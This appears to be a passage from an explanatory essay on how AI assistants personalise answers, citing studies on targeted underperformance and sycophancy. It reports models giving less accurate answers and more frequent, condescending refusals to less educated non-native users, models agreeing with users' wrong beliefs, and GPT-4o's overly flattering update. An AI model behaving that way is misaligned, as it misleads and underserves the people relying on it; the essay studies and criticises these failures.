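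In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 by placing a short biography of the user before multiple-choice questions. The users described varied in education, command of English and country of origin. Accuracy generally fell for users with less education or weaker English, and fell most for those with both. Claude 3 Opus refused to answer nearly 11% of questions from less educated users who were not native speakers, compared with 3.6% without a biography. Its refusals to less educated users were often condescending.

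A simpler explanation may suit some readers better, but the correct option in a multiple-choice question is the same for everyone, so choosing a wrong one can't be a helpful simplification. However, the biographies were artificial and described people much more bluntly than most users describe themselves. All three models are also long out of date, and the problem could be much larger or smaller in current assistants.

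It is difficult for users to notice when personalisation has given them a worse answer, because each sees only her own. The Model Spec says that users should never have to wonder whether they would have received a better answer without personalisation. Developers can check this by sending the same question with different descriptions of the user and comparing the answers, but users can't easily do so themselves.

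### Fitting the answer to what the user believes

An assistant that adapts to what a user knows may also adapt to what she wrongly believes. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model tells people what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found it in five AI assistants. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a factual question, accuracy fell by as much as 27%. They also found, in human ratings that developers use for training, that people were more likely to prefer a response if it matched their views.

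Training on users' approval can teach a model to agree with them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering. The current Model Spec warns that a model optimised for immediate approval fails people where they most need its help.

This makes satisfaction a particularly poor test of an assistant that adapts to its users. The graduate students who tried PASSING gave its answers high ratings for helpfulness and appropriateness. An assistant that agreed with Irene that 38 is "probably just my age" might also score highly. She could find the answer clear, reassuring and at the right level, and then not go back for the second test.

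To explain something to a person, an assistant needs to know what she believes. The user who thought that a large aperture was for zooming in needed to be told that aperture and magnification are different things, which a specialist would not need to hear. The assistant should add a sentence about this for her without changing what the answer says about telescopes.

### What a good teacher keeps the same

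The natural reply to these worries is that teachers adjust the wording and depth of their explanations to suit their pupils every day without lying to them. A physics teacher might use buckets of rain for ten-year-olds and an equation for undergraduates, while telling both the same fact, that a telescope twice as wide collects four times the light.

This is a good standard that developers can test. An expert who reads the novice's version should find it incomplete but not false. The reply also explains why adapting to expertise is less suspect than adapting to opinions, since a teacher should fit her words to a pupil's vocabulary without repeating the pupil's mistakes.

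This requirement is harder to meet than it sounds. GPT-5 rated PASSING's answers about as accurate as those of the other agents in most of the tests. But with DeepSeek on the academic questions, they scored 4.08 out of 5, compared with 4.26 for an agent that simply guessed the user's level. The difference is small, and Cao and Huang did not report whether it was significant. Still, each rewriting is another chance to introduce an error, as XstrAI's patient versions showed.

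An answer can also mislead by leaving something out, even if every sentence in it is true. Irene's answer would still be true without the line about painkillers, but a teacher who knew she had a sore knee would never omit it. The teacher would know about the knee because she has met Irene and will see her again next week. An assistant often has only one message to go on, so it has to decide which facts everyone should get.
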